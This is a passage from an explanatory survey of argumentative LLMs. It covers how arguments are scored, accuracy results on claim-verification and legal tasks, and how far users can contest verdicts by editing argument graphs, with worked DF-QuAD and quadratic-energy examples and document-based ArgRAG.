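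Freedman and colleagues suggest that even powerful models may have a limited ability to write and score arguments without training for the task. If so, the trade-off could shrink as scoring improves.

### Other ways to score an argument

Kevin Zhou and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original ArgLLM paper, tried to find better scores in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*. They compared direct prompting, in which the model simply states a percentage, with three established measures of a model's uncertainty. All three measures start by having the model write ten versions of an argument:

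- Semantic entropy groups versions with similar meanings. If the versions fall into many groups, the model counts as uncertain.
- Eccentricity uses a second model to judge how strongly the versions imply one another, and then measures how far they lie from a common centre.
- LUQ, short for Long-text Uncertainty Quantification, looks at how far the versions imply or contradict one another.

Zhou and colleagues used the same three sets of 500 claims with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini, all released in mid-2024. With two depths and two kinds of root, this gave 36 configurations. Direct prompting was the most accurate method in 25 of them, and in the other 11 it was never significantly worse than the best. LUQ came first in ten configurations, including one tie with direct prompting. Semantic entropy and eccentricity each came first in one, though semantic entropy couldn't run on GPT-4o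 mini because it needs access to the model's internal probabilities.

The sampling methods did worst with a neutral root. Eccentricity scored between 0.45 and 0.55 in all 18 neutral configurations, which is close to chance. Semantic entropy with Gemma 2 did little better, scoring between 0.47 and 0.56. Direct prompting scored between 0.57 and 0.76.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that it is hard to compare the meanings of several versions of a long, contentious argument. They also had to convert the raw scores into numbers between 0 and 1, which probably made the three sampling methods perform worse. A more basic problem is that these methods measure how consistently a model writes an argument, so a bad argument that the model produced ten times would get a high confidence score.

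The near-random scores from eccentricity give another way to see how much an estimated root depends on its arguments. Zhou and colleagues always obtained the root's own score by direct prompting, because the other methods only work on text the model has written. Changing the scoring method therefore changed only how the arguments were scored. The table shows accuracy calculated from their results and averaged over the three models, three datasets and two depths.

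| Method of scoring the arguments | Neutral root | Estimated root |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Eccentricity | 0.51 | 0.64 |

Replacing the best argument scores with nearly useless ones lowered accuracy by almost 14 points with a neutral root, but by only four with an estimated root, which uses the model's confidence. On average, an estimated root with nearly useless argument scores was as accurate as a neutral root with the best ones. With Gemma 2 on TruthfulClaim at depth 2, the eccentricity scoring method had an accuracy of 0.50 from a neutral root and 0.74 from an estimated one, the highest of any scoring method in that setting.

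Poor scores could still reduce accuracy. For GPT-4o mini on TruthfulClaim at depth 1, scoring with eccentricity instead of direct prompting lowered the accuracy of the estimated root from 0.82 to 0.72. The arguments can therefore shift a correct initial judgement in the wrong direction.

Zhou and colleagues also checked how well the final strength worked as a probability. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). Direct prompting had the best Brier score in 18 of the 36 configurations, a smaller advantage than it had for accuracy. They caution that their models were small compared with the leading ones and that they ran each configuration only once.

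Another possible weakness is that the models may have seen the original questions during training, since the source datasets are popular. Zhou and colleagues think ArgLLMs reduce this risk, because the model writes and scores arguments instead of answering the questions. This reasoning is more convincing when the root is neutral. With an estimated root, the model also rates the claim itself, and a remembered answer could raise or lower that rating.

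### Why scoring is difficult

A language model can often write a plausible argument for either side of a claim, and because it scores each argument separately, it may give both 80%. If the root is neutral, the result is a tie, and the claim is classed as false. When half the claims in a set are false, this is no more accurate than guessing.

Research outside claim verification also suggests that judging arguments is a weak point. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combines 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets and tests eleven models, the most powerful being GPT-4.1, released in April 2025. The tasks cover finding arguments in a text, identifying their perspective, assessing their quality, recognising patterns of reasoning and writing new arguments. In the quality tasks, models choose the better of two arguments, rate arguments on a scale or decide whether a claim needs revision.

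Ajjour and colleagues conclude that assessing quality seems to be the hardest of these skills for language models. GPT-4.1's best F1 score on it was 0.48, compared with 0.66 for identifying perspectives and 0.56 for reasoning tasks. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. The researchers measured writing differently, so its higher scores aren't comparable.

Larger models were not consistently better judges of quality. In zero-shot tests, where the model gets instructions but no examples, moving to a larger model in the same family never raised the quality score by more than 0.062, and it lowered the score in the Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 families. Asking models to reason first helped most of them, but not GPT-4.1.

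ArgBench only partly measures what an ArgLLM needs, because several of its tasks involve rating how well an argument is made, whereas the ArgLLM scoring prompt also covers whether its content is true. A model with good medical knowledge could therefore score medical arguments better than its ArgBench results suggest. Still, the benchmark's overall results make it seem less likely that a larger model alone will solve the problem.

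### Comparing arguments directly

One remedy is to let the model see both arguments. *Adaptive Collaboration of Arena-Based Argumentative LLMs for Explainable and Contestable Legal Reasoning* (Cao, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes ACAL, a legal reasoning system built on ArgLLMs. When two opposing arguments have scores less than 0.2 apart, a language model acts as a legal expert and decides which is stronger. An argument's score rises by up to 0.15 if it wins most of its comparisons and falls by up to 0.15 if it loses most of them.

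Cao and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a model released in 2025, on a task about hearsay, an American rule of evidence that covers certain statements made outside court. The system was 64.9% accurate without the comparisons and 72.8% accurate with them, while chain of thought reached 69.2%. Cao and colleagues present the 64.9% as a result for plain ArgLLMs, but they had removed only their two new components. The system still used specialist legal roles and retrieved legal texts, and it computed strengths with quadratic energy instead of DF-QuAD.

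The other component, a "Final Judge" model, reanalyses claims whose final strength is between 0.49 and 0.51 and gives a binding answer. Used alone, it lowered accuracy to 62.8%, but together with the comparisons it brought the system to 74.5%, the same as an ordinary debate between several models with no argument graph. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash, ACAL scored 76.7% on the same task, slightly behind chain of thought at 77.2% and debate at 77.6%.

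*ART* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with a tournament. A separate judge model compares every supporting argument with every attacking argument and picks a winner each time. This lets the outcome depend on how the arguments compare, but it also returns more of the decision to a language model. A user can't check the judge's preference for one argument over another the way they can check DF-QuAD's arithmetic. In ACAL's borderline cases, the judge does its own analysis, so changing the graph wouldn't necessarily change the answer.

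### What legal experts made of the arguments

Law suits this kind of system because lawyers already work with arguments on two sides. Lindsay and colleagues (2025) applied the approach to two legal entailment tasks from COLIEE 2025, a competition in processing legal text. In an entailment task, a system decides whether one text follows from another. In Task 4, for instance, the system receives a legal statement and the relevant articles of a statute, and answers yes or no.

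Task 4 tested systems on only 74 questions from the Japanese bar examination, according to *NOWJ@COLIEE 2025* (2025), a report from one of the competing teams. One extra correct answer therefore raised a system's accuracy by more than a percentage point. Competitors also had to use open models released before a set date, according to the same team's later report, *NOWJ@COLIEE 2026* (2026). The results therefore don't cover the strongest commercial systems of the time. The winning team relied mainly on few-shot prompting, or giving the model some worked examples before the question.

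Lindsay and colleagues also ran a pilot with legal experts, who found the arguments on the correct side sound in 17 of 20 explanations. This is encouraging, because a verdict can be right even when the arguments for it are poor, and accuracy figures don't measure the quality of the arguments. But with only 20 explanations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 62% to 97%.

Judging the arguments on the correct side is also easier than a real user's task, because she doesn't know in advance which side is correct, and a fluent argument for the wrong side might convince her just as well. The 17 sound explanations don't show that experts could spot a wrong verdict or tell when an argument had the wrong score, or that the sound arguments decided the verdicts.

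### Training the model to argue

The Imperial group has also tried to improve the arguments and scores by training. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, from May 2026, describes a system that always gives the root claim a neutral starting score, so it can't rely on the model's confidence in the claim. It writes any number of arguments for and against the claim, in a single layer. If the claim's final strength falls in a middle range, the verdict is "uncertain".

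Training has three stages. The scoring model first learns to reproduce the scores that an untrained language model gives when prompted. In the second stage, it scores arguments about claims with known labels, and DF-QuAD computes each claim's final strength. Training then adjusts the scoring model to reduce the squared difference between that strength and a target of 1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one and 0.5 for an uncertain one. In the last stage, the writing model produces several sets of arguments for each claim and receives a higher reward for sets that bring the final strength closer to the correct verdict.

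On two datasets, the trained system did better than earlier argumentative methods and was competitive with models that predict the verdict directly. This is the best evidence so far that the low accuracy of neutral roots comes from untrained writing and scoring rather than from the argument graph itself.

Training on verdicts also carries a risk. Because the scoring model sees the claim as well as the argument, it could learn to recognise true claims and give their supporting arguments high scores regardless of content. The verdicts would improve, but the scores would no longer describe the arguments. The researchers propose two additional training goals that might limit this. One rewards the model for giving similar scores to paraphrases of the same argument, and the other rewards it for ranking arguments in a given order. Neither would stop the model from favouring one side of a claim as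 a whole.

### A test on a 2026 model

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2023 to 2025. Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, used Zhou and colleagues' released code to run ArgLLMs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. ArgLLMs reached 65.7% accuracy at depth 1 and 64.6% at depth 2. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 74.4% when asked directly.

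The tasks were quite different from fact-checking. Han and colleagues used six collections of debates and discussions, including online debates, arguments before the US Supreme Court and Wikipedia discussions about deleting articles. The system read the full discussion and judged a statement about its outcome, such as that the petitioner won. An ArgLLM writes its own arguments for and against that statement, although the transcript already contains the participants' arguments. A weak result on these tasks doesn't show that ArgLLMs on a 2026 model would do badly on TruthfulClaim or MedClaim. Han and colleagues also turned off the model's extended reasoning and were comparing ArgLLMs with their own method.

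In that method, called Qnt-Arg, the language model writes arguments from the point of view of each speaker in the discussion. It reached 78.4% accuracy at depth 2, using the same family of formulas as ArgLLMs. Most of that accuracy was available without any arguments. A separate "decision model", which assigns scores to a fixed set of answers, supplied the root's base score and was 77.0% accurate by itself, 1.4 points below the complete system. Accuracy fell when Han and colleagues replaced the decision model's score with a neutral 0.5.

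## What can a user change, and what is guaranteed to follow?

The accuracy figures so far describe verdicts that nobody had challenged. To challenge a verdict, a user edits the graph and reruns the formula. Freedman and colleagues prove that under DF-QuAD a single edit never moves the claim's strength in the wrong direction, but they don't prove that the strength will move at all. Whether the verdict changes depends heavily on the claim's base score.

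### Editing the graph

ArgLLM-App, which Dejl and colleagues presented in May 2026 at AAMAS, a conference on multi-agent systems, lets users edit the argument graph directly. They can change an argument's base score with a slider or use "Add" buttons to attach a new supporter or attacker to it, and the app then recalculates the claim's strength. The graph in the demonstration has seven arguments, including the claim "Ukraine will join the EU before 2030". The app generates at most two layers of arguments, but users can extend the graph, and the demonstration shows someone about to add a supporter in a third layer.

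People who would rather not work on a graph can instead type information into a chat, and the app turns it into attackers or supporters of the relevant arguments. They can also upload a PDF. The app adds the PDF's text to the language model's prompts, so the historian could supply her page from the Spanish index before the model writes anything about Kepler.

Both options leave more decisions to the software. In the chat, the app classifies a remark as an attack or a support and assigns it to an argument. A PDF can change every argument and score in the graph. Freedman and colleagues' guarantees apply only to a single known change to an existing graph, so they don't cover a misplaced remark or a new graph written by the model.

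The app is a prototype. It runs only on OpenAI's models, and it handles one yes-or-no decision and one user at a time. Two experts who disagree about a score can't yet debate it inside the app.

Freedman and colleagues give an example in which a user successfully contests a verdict on a claim from StrategyClaim. The system, running on Mixtral, wrongly judges the claim false. The user notices fallacious reasoning in the attacking argument and lowers its base score from 0.9 to 0.5, which changes the verdict to true. In their other example, a user changes the verdict from false to true by adding a supporting argument.

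The first edit had to be fairly large. If the root was neutral and the graph had one layer, the supporter must have scored more than 0.5 and no more than 0.9. With a supporter at 0.55, lowering the attacker to 0.6 would have left the verdict false, even though the user had found a real fault. The two illustrations show that an edit can correct a verdict, but not how often this happens, and the paper leaves tests with people to future work.

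### What the proof promises

Freedman and colleagues call an argument below the claim pro if the path from it to the claim contains an even number of attacks, and con if the number is odd. One remark in the two-layer example about milk and coughs is that few researchers have looked. It attacks the argument about missing studies, which attacks the claim, so its path contains two attacks and the remark is pro.

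They then define two properties that a formula may have:

- Base score contestability: raising the base score of one pro argument, with everything else unchanged, never lowers the claim's final strength. Raising the base score of one con argument never raises it.
- Argument relation contestability: adding one pro argument never lowers the claim's final strength, and adding one con argument never raises it.

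Their Proposition 1 states that DF-QuAD has both properties. The proof traces the effect of an edit up the tree. Raising an argument's base score can't lower its final strength. If the argument supports the one above it, the strength of the one above can't fall either, and if it attacks the one above, that strength can't rise. Each attack on the path reverses the direction of the effect, so an even number of attacks leaves the direction unchanged. Every argument has only one path to the claim, so the edit can't also have an opposite effect through another path.

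The effect of adding an argument needs no separate proof. In DF-QuAD, an argument with strength 0 makes no difference, so adding an argument with a base score of 0.6 has the same effect as raising an existing argument's base score from 0 to 0.6.

The historian has no such guarantee when she argues with a chatbot, where a true statement might increase the model's confidence in its wrong answer. But both properties allow the claim's strength to stay the same, so a formula that gave every claim a strength of 0.5, whatever the arguments, would satisfy them.

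### When an edit has no effect

Proposition 1 doesn't establish that modifying the graph will change the output under DF-QuAD, although Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that it "will have a measurable effect on the output". Suppose a claim has two attackers, one with strength 1 and one with strength 0.8. The combined attack is already 1, so lowering the second attacker's strength to 0.1 doesn't change the claim's strength.

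The paper's supplement defines strict versions of the two properties, which require every such edit to change the claim's final strength unless that strength is already 1. Freedman and colleagues state that quadratic energy satisfies these versions but DF-QuAD doesn't. In the last example, the second attacker would still have an effect under quadratic energy.

Even for quadratic energy, that exception misses some edits that have no effect. Take a claim with a base score of 0, an attacker at 0.9 and a supporter at 0.3. Its final strength is 0. If a user raises the supporter to 0.6, the attack is still stronger, so the final strength stays at 0. The same can happen further down the graph, where an edit below an argument that stays at 0 or 1 doesn't affect the claim through that argument.

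Both formulas guarantee the "measurable effect" if every base score lies strictly between 0 and 1, because then no final strength reaches 0 or 1 and each step of both calculations responds to any change in its inputs. But the scoring prompt allows the model to answer 0% or 100%, and a user who feels certain may also choose an extreme score.

The paper's statement that arguments no longer affect a claim whose strength is 0 or 1 is true only of edits that push the claim further in the same direction. Edits in the opposite direction can still change it. For example, a neutral claim with a single attacker at strength 1 has a final strength of 0, but lowering that attacker to 0.5 raises the claim to 0.25.

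A claim's score can also move too little to matter. If a neutral claim has one supporter and one attacker, both at 0.5, raising the supporter to 0.55 brings the claim to 0.525 under DF-QuAD but only 0.501 under quadratic energy. The verdict changes here because the two sides were tied. If the claim starts well below 0.5, edits of this size make no difference a user would notice.

### How the root limits a contest

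The root's base score determines how much support a contested claim needs. Suppose it is v₀, somewhere below 0.5, and support exceeds attack by d. Under DF-QuAD the claim's final strength is v₀ + (1 − v₀) × d. For the verdict to be true, this must be greater than 0.5, which means:

d > (0.5 − v₀) / (1 − v₀)

For quadratic energy, the same steps give a lead of more than √(1 − 2v₀). Here the lead is the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers' strengths. With one argument on each side, the lead means the same thing under both rules.

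| Root's base score | Lead needed, DF-QuAD | Lead needed, quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | more than 0 | more than 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.167 | 0.447 |
| 0.3 | 0.286 | 0.632 |
| 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.775 |
| 0.1 | 0.444 | 0.894 |

DF-QuAD requires a smaller lead than quadratic energy, but it also caps what a user can gain by adding supporters, because their combined strength can't exceed 1. If the combined attack is 0.7, the greatest possible lead is 0.3. With a root at 0.2, no number of supporters can make the claim true, and the user has to weaken an attacker. Adding supporters is enough only if the combined attack is below 0.5 / (1 − v₀), which is 0.625 for this root. Quadratic energy has no such cap, so enough supporters will make the claim true whatever the root's value.

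In the milk example, suppose a user thinks the lack of studies is weak evidence about a household remedy. She lowers the base score of the argument about missing studies to 0.4, while the traditional-remedy argument stays at its final strength of 0.56. The table also shows the result of lowering that base score to 0.

| Base score of the argument about studies | 0.7 (original) | 0.4 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
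| Its final strength | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Support minus attack | −0.20 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Claim, root at 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Claim, root at 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.232 | 0.488 |

The first edit turns the verdict from false to true when the root is neutral. With a root at 0.2, the same edit raises the claim's score from 0.16 to only 0.232, far short of the threshold. The verdict therefore stays false, even though every number moves in the direction the proof guarantees.

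Lowering the argument's base score to 0 isn't enough either, because the remark that doctors don't recommend milk still supports the argument and raises it back to 0.20. The lead is then 0.36, but the claim needs more than 0.375. To remove the argument's effect completely, she would also have to lower the doctors' remark to 0.2 or less.

She might prefer to contest the root's own base score, since that score decided the outcome against her. Neither property covers this, because the root is neither pro nor con. Dejl and colleagues also describe the sliders as a way to correct the confidence in evidence. Editing the root's score would be close to typing in the answer. The model's starting score comes with no argument she could rebut, so she can only replace one number with another.

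The estimated root, which made ArgLLMs more accurate in the tests, also makes them harder to contest. This isn't necessarily a defect, because if the model has good grounds for starting at 0.2, one doubtful edit shouldn't reverse its verdict, as it could with a neutral root. But the graph doesn't show whether the model has good grounds.

### Vetoes and repeated arguments

Under DF-QuAD, once an attacker reaches strength 1, the claim's final strength equals its base score multiplied by the combined strength of its supporters. At best, supporters can therefore cancel the attack and return the claim to its base score. A claim with a neutral base score of 0.5 can't rise above 0.5, so the verdict is false however many supporting arguments a user adds.

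A user can in effect veto a neutral claim by attaching one attacker and scoring it at 1. To undo this, someone has to challenge the attacker itself. An objection with a strength of 0.3 would lower the attacker to 0.7, and the supporters could then affect the verdict again. If the claim starts at 0.8, however, a combined support of more than 0.625 keeps the verdict true even with the attacker at 1.

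Wide graphs come close to the same condition without any extreme scores. At the app's largest setting, a claim could have four supporters with a final strength of 0.7 each and four attackers with 0.6 each. DF-QuAD combines the supporters to 0.992 and the attackers to 0.974. The supporters' combined strength is higher by less than 0.02, so with a neutral root the claim is only narrowly judged true. With one argument on each side, the difference would be 0.1.

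With a root at 0.2, the claim in this wide graph is judged false, and a user who tries to change that by eliminating attackers one at a time has to eliminate three of the four. After she reduces the first to zero, the remaining three still combine to an attack of 0.936. After the second, the attack is 0.84 and the claim has risen to only about 0.32, so a user who found just two bad arguments would raise the claim's score with each correction but would not change the verdict. The claim passes 0.5 when she eliminates the third.

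Repeating an argument can change the decision, because DF-QuAD treats a paraphrase as a new argument. Suppose a neutral claim, with a base score of 0.5, has a supporter at 0.6 and an attacker at 0.7. The claim scores 0.45 and is judged false. A user then rewords the supporter and adds it again at 0.6. The two versions combine to 0.84, which exceeds the attacker by 0.14, so the claim rises to 0.57 and is judged true, although the user has added nothing new. Quadratic energy adds the two supporters' scores to get 1.2, which raises the claim to 0.60.

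Both contestability properties hold in this case, since the user added a pro argument and the claim's strength didn't fall. The same guarantee applies whether the user adds a paraphrase, a forged document or a genuine discovery. Contestability is meant for sound challenges, but the formula doesn't test whether a challenge is sound, so someone has to judge that from outside the graph.

### Which score matters most?

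A user faced with 73 arguments needs to know which ones to check. Freedman and colleagues suggest extracting explanations from large graphs so that people can check only the most significant parts. One such explanation is an argument attribution, a number that measures how much an argument contributes to the claim's strength. *Argument Attribution Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks (Technical Report)* (Yin, Potyka and Toni, 2023) develops attributions for DF-QuAD.

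*Explaining Arguments' Strength* (2024) describes a flaw in measuring an argument's contribution by deleting it and seeing what changes. Deletion also cuts off everything below the argument, so the measure can include the effects of other arguments. If a user deletes the argument about missing studies from the milk graph, the claim rises from 0.40 to 0.78, but part of that 0.38 difference comes from the remark about doctors. Delobelle and Villata proposed in 2019 to cut the links into the argument before deleting it. Measured this way, the argument contributes 0.35.

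Yin and colleagues instead use a gradient (a partial derivative), which measures how fast the claim's final strength changes as one argument's base score changes. A value of −0.40 means that raising the base score by 0.01 lowers the claim's strength by about 0.004. The next table gives these values for the milk example with a neutral root, along with the change to each base score that would be enough on its own to make the claim true.

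| Score | Current value | Attribution | Change that makes the claim true |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim's own base score | 0.5 | 0.80 | raise above 0.625 |
| Milk is a traditional remedy | 0.8 | 0.35 | none is enough |
| Many traditional remedies don't work | 0.6 | −0.40 | lower below 0.35 |
| Families wouldn't keep using a useless one | 0.3 | 0.40 | raise above 0.55 |
| No studies confirm it | 0.7 | −0.40 | lower below 0.45 |
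| Few researchers have looked | 0.2 | 0.15 | raise above 0.6 |
| Doctors don't recommend it | 0.4 | −0.15 | none is enough |

The claim is twice as sensitive to its own base score as to any argument's, even when the claim's base score is neutral. Three arguments share the highest sensitivity, 0.40, and two of them are in the second layer, so a user who read only the two main arguments would miss those two.

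Attributions are less reliable as a guide to larger edits. The traditional-remedy argument has a fairly high attribution of 0.35, but raising its score to the maximum of 1 would still leave the claim rated false. The remark about researchers has an attribution of only 0.15, but raising its score could change the verdict. Its influence grows once it becomes stronger than the remark about doctors, and the attribution doesn't reflect this growth because it is a gradient measured at the current scores.

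Other researchers have attributed influence to the links between arguments. One approach uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result fairly among the players who produced it. Any attribution method ranks the parts of a graph by influence, so the mistake a user is looking for can be near the bottom of the list, below an argument that is true and well scored.

### Asking for the edits directly

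The last column of the table shows what would have to be different for the verdict to change, which is the question a challenger is more likely to ask. A counterfactual explanation shows this for the whole graph. *CE-QArg* (2024), by the same three researchers, describes an algorithm that looks for new base scores that would give a chosen argument a desired strength. An argument's polarity determines whether the algorithm raises or lowers its base score, and its priority determines by how much. The evaluation used randomly generated graphs.

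*Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to decisions with several possible outcomes. In its loan example, the graph has one argument for accepting an application and another for rejecting it, and the lender accepts only if the first ends up stronger. A strength change explanation is a set of new base scores that puts the outcomes in the desired order. The best one changes the scores by the smallest total amount.

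The person asking can also specify which arguments are open to change. Kampik and colleagues call these the mutable set. This restriction is useful because an applicant might be able to dispute her recorded income but have no say in the bank's view of risk. With the restriction, however, an explanation may not exist. For example, if no mutable argument has a path to the outcomes, nothing the applicant changes can affect the decision.

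For example, the milk claim with a root at 0.2 has no explanation if the argument about missing studies is the only mutable one, because even setting that argument's score to 0 leaves the claim at 0.488. Knowing this would save a user from adjusting the score to no effect.

Kampik and colleagues find explanations using gradient descent, a standard way of improving a result in small steps. In each of up to 100 rounds, the program calculates how far the outcomes are from the desired order, nudges each mutable score to see which direction helps, and adjusts all of them accordingly. They tested the method under DF-QuAD on synthetic graphs of four shapes, with 100 graphs per shape. The graphs had 59 to 104 arguments arranged in layers, with random scores and random attack and support links.

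| Arguments the program could change | Successful searches, by graph shape |
|---|---|
| First layer only, furthest from the outcomes | 0–3% |
| Layers between the first and the outcomes | 24–87% |
| All arguments, including the outcomes | 99–100% |

The near-perfect row covers an easy case. Kampik and colleagues explain that a solution always exists when everything is mutable, because the program can give the outcomes base scores in the desired order and set every other score to 0. For an ArgLLM, that would be like overwriting the root's score and discarding the arguments. The first row is closer to the situation of someone who can dispute only the basic evidence. If the search fails there, a solution may not exist, or the program may have stopped too early or got stuck.

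These results may understate how well such a search would work on an ArgLLM's graph. In the test graphs, each argument was linked to every argument in the next layer, so it could help an outcome by one route and harm it by another. Kampik and colleagues note that in such graphs, a small increase in a score can have a positive effect while a slightly larger increase has a negative one. This cannot happen in a tree where each argument has only one path to the claim.

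Even when the search succeeds, a person may find the result hard to use. In the smallest graphs, when everything could be changed, the program changed scores by an average of 0.15 per argument across 59 arguments. An applicant could learn from a list of dozens of small adjustments that a different decision was possible, but she couldn't present that list to a lender as an objection.

### Changing the links instead of the scores

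An ArgLLM's base score combines an argument's truth with its relevance. Edge-weighted argument graphs can separate the two by giving each attack or support link a weight from 0 to 1. The formula multiplies an argument's strength by that weight before passing it on. A user might accept that no studies confirm the claim but think this hardly matters for a household remedy. They could then lower the link's weight without changing the argument's score.

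*Contestability in Edge-Weighted Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, KR 2026) presents a method for finding such changes. In its preprint, *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, a user names an argument and the strength she wants it to have, and the algorithm looks for link weights that produce that strength.

Changing the link weights can only move an argument's strength within a certain range. The strength is highest when every support link has a weight of 1 and every attack link has a weight of 0. It is lowest when the direct attacks on the argument have a weight of 1 and its direct supports have 0, while further down the graph all supports have 1 and all attacks have 0. Every strength between these two extremes is provably attainable.

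The preprint's introductory example shows how little changing the weights can move a rating. A film recommender gives a film a rating, or strength, of 0.827, and a user would prefer 0.3. The rating depends on arguments about the film's acting, themes and writing, all of which are weak in this graph. Setting the weight of the acting to 0 lowers the rating only to 0.802. The strengths given in the preprint imply that no choice of weights can bring it below about 0.78. The rating comes almost entirely from the film's base score, much as a confidently scored root claim can outweigh its arguments in an ArgLLM.

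For an attainable target, the algorithm works in a loop:

1. It increases one link's weight by 0.00001, recalculates the strength of the chosen argument, and divides the change in strength by the change in weight. This gives the link's influence. It does the same for every other link.
2. If the strength is too low, it moves each weight in proportion to its influence, raising the helpful links and lowering the harmful ones. If the strength is too high, it does the reverse. Weights stay between 0 and 1.
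3. It recalculates the strength and stops if the result is within 0.01 of the target. Otherwise it goes back to step 1, for up to 1,000 rounds.

If the loop ends without success, the algorithm starts again from different weights.

The algorithm was tested on random graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, with 100 graphs for each size, under DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and a version of the Euler-based semantics. It reached its target every time, in at most four attempts per graph, and the average run took less than 1.5 seconds. It also succeeded on every graph built to resemble a small neural network, the largest of which had 904 links. Runs on the slowest group of these graphs took 12.5 seconds on average.

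The 100% success rate is partly due to the choice of target. The researchers always aimed for the midpoint between the lowest and highest attainable strengths, which is certain to be attainable and is as far as possible from both limits. A person contesting a verdict wants to move the claim's strength to the other side of 0.5, which may be near the edge of the attainable range or outside it. Given how the researchers generated the links, about 13% of the smaller test graphs would also have been trivial, because nothing attacked or supported the chosen argument and its strength was therefore fixed.

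All these graphs were synthetic. The preprint leaves real applications and user studies to future work. ArgLLMs don't currently use link weights, so applying the method to them would require a language model or a person to supply a weight for every link.

### Finding edits for the wrong verdict

All of these search tools take the desired result as an input, and none checks whether it is correct. A lobbyist who wants a false claim to come out true can ask the same question as the historian and get equally good instructions. In the milk example, he would learn that lowering the score of the argument about studies from 0.7 to just under 0.45 is enough. He could then defend 0.44 as a reasonable opinion, because nobody can measure the score precisely.

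An honest user could make a similar mistake. If she is already convinced that a verdict is wrong and sees a list of edits that would reverse it, she may accept whichever edit looks most plausible. She would then be choosing a score because of the verdict it produces, although the graph is meant to derive the verdict from the scores.

The same list can help someone checking the decision. A reviewer who knows that the verdict depends on whether one argument scores above or below 0.45 can concentrate on that argument and ask for evidence. If the system keeps the original score, the reviewer can also see that a user has changed it from 0.7 to 0.44, which would be good reason for suspicion. Kampik and colleagues' mutable set offers another safeguard, since an organisation could decide in advance which scores a challenger may alter, but the organisation could also use it to shield its weakest assumptions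 from challenge.

How a user enters an objection also matters. In Freedman and colleagues' example, the user lowered an attacking argument from 0.9 to 0.5 because its reasoning was fallacious, but only the new number entered the formula. She could instead have added her reason as an attack on that argument. If the argument had no other attackers or supporters, an objection with a strength of about 0.44 would also have weakened it to 0.5. The graph would then contain her reason, and the next user could dispute it.

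## Can arguments come from documents, and can corrections last?

A reason that someone adds to an ArgLLM's graph stays in that graph. If another historian submits the claim about Kepler a day later, the language model writes and scores new arguments, so the first historian's correction has no effect. A correction that changes only the current case is a local contestation. A global contestation changes something that later cases also use, such as the lender's rule about career breaks.

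The original method also generates arguments only from what the model learned in training and any context supplied with the claim. Mixtral's argument that precise historical records were lacking included no source that a historian could look up. Since 2025, researchers have built argument graphs from documents, and in 2026 the Imperial group published a system in which a correction carries over to later cases.

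### Turning passages into arguments

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program finds passages related to a question and adds them to a language model's prompt. Irrelevant or contradictory passages can mislead the model, and users can't see how it weighed them. In *ArgRAG*, Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025) keep the search but compute the verdict from an argument graph. They work at Stuttgart, Bosch, Cardiff and several other institutions, not at Imperial, although Potyka has often written with the Imperial group.

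ArgRAG works in four steps:

1. The search program retrieves the five or ten passages closest to the claim, and each passage becomes an argument.
2. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. The system discards the irrelevant ones.
3. The model lists pairs of remaining passages that reinforce or conflict with each other, and the system links each pair in both directions.
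4. Quadratic energy gives the claim's final strength. The claim counts as true at 0.5 or above.

The claim and all the passages start with a base score of 0.5. The language model only decides which passages are relevant to the claim and whether each one supports or attacks it. It doesn't write arguments or assign scores, which removes the step that caused ArgLLMs the most trouble.

Because the passages have equal scores, the verdict would be a majority vote if there were no links between them, with ties counting as true. Zhu and colleagues tested this simpler version and found it more accurate than asking the model without any documents. Adding the links raised accuracy further, especially on political claims with misleading evidence, but also made the results more sensitive to the wording of the prompts.

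A user can contest a base score or the label that marks a link as support or attack. In one example, ArgRAG accepts a claim that two passages support and one contradicts. A user who looks at the underlying studies might trust the first supporting passage less and lower its base score from 0.5 to 0.1, and trust the contradicting passage more and raise its score from 0.5 to 0.9. The claim's strength then drops to 0.46, and the system rejects it. If the model has misread a passage, the user can also change an attack to a support or remove the link.

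ArgRAG's graphs contain loops because the links between passages run both ways, while Freedman and colleagues' proof about the direction of an edit's effect covers only trees. The direction should still be predictable if the labels are consistent, with passages on the same side reinforcing each other and passages on opposite sides conflicting. But nothing ensures that the model labels them this way. If it labels a supporting passage as reinforcing a contradicting one, raising the supporting passage's score would help the claim directly and hurt it through the contradicting passage.

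### Accuracy with documents

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on two collections of claims. PubHealth contains 11,832 claims about public health, and the system searched a December 2018 copy of English Wikipedia for evidence. RAGuard contains 2,648 claims by US presidential candidates and 16,331 documents from Reddit discussions, many of them misleading. The table shows accuracy when the search returned ten passages.

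| Claims and model | No documents | Ordinary RAG | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.826 | 0.735 | 0.838 |
| PubHealth, GPT-4o mini | 0.840 | 0.722 | 0.855 |
| PubHealth, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.838 | 0.670 | 0.898 |
| RAGuard, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.768 | 0.697 | 0.804 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4o mini | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.813 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4.1 mini | 0.725 | 0.716 | 0.804 |

ArgRAG was more accurate than the model alone in all six cases, by about four points on average. Ordinary RAG did worse than the model alone in every case. So did nearly all the variants that prompted the model to ignore irrelevant passages, explain its answer or reason step by step. Giving a model documents can therefore make it worse at fact-checking, and ArgRAG seems to avoid this.

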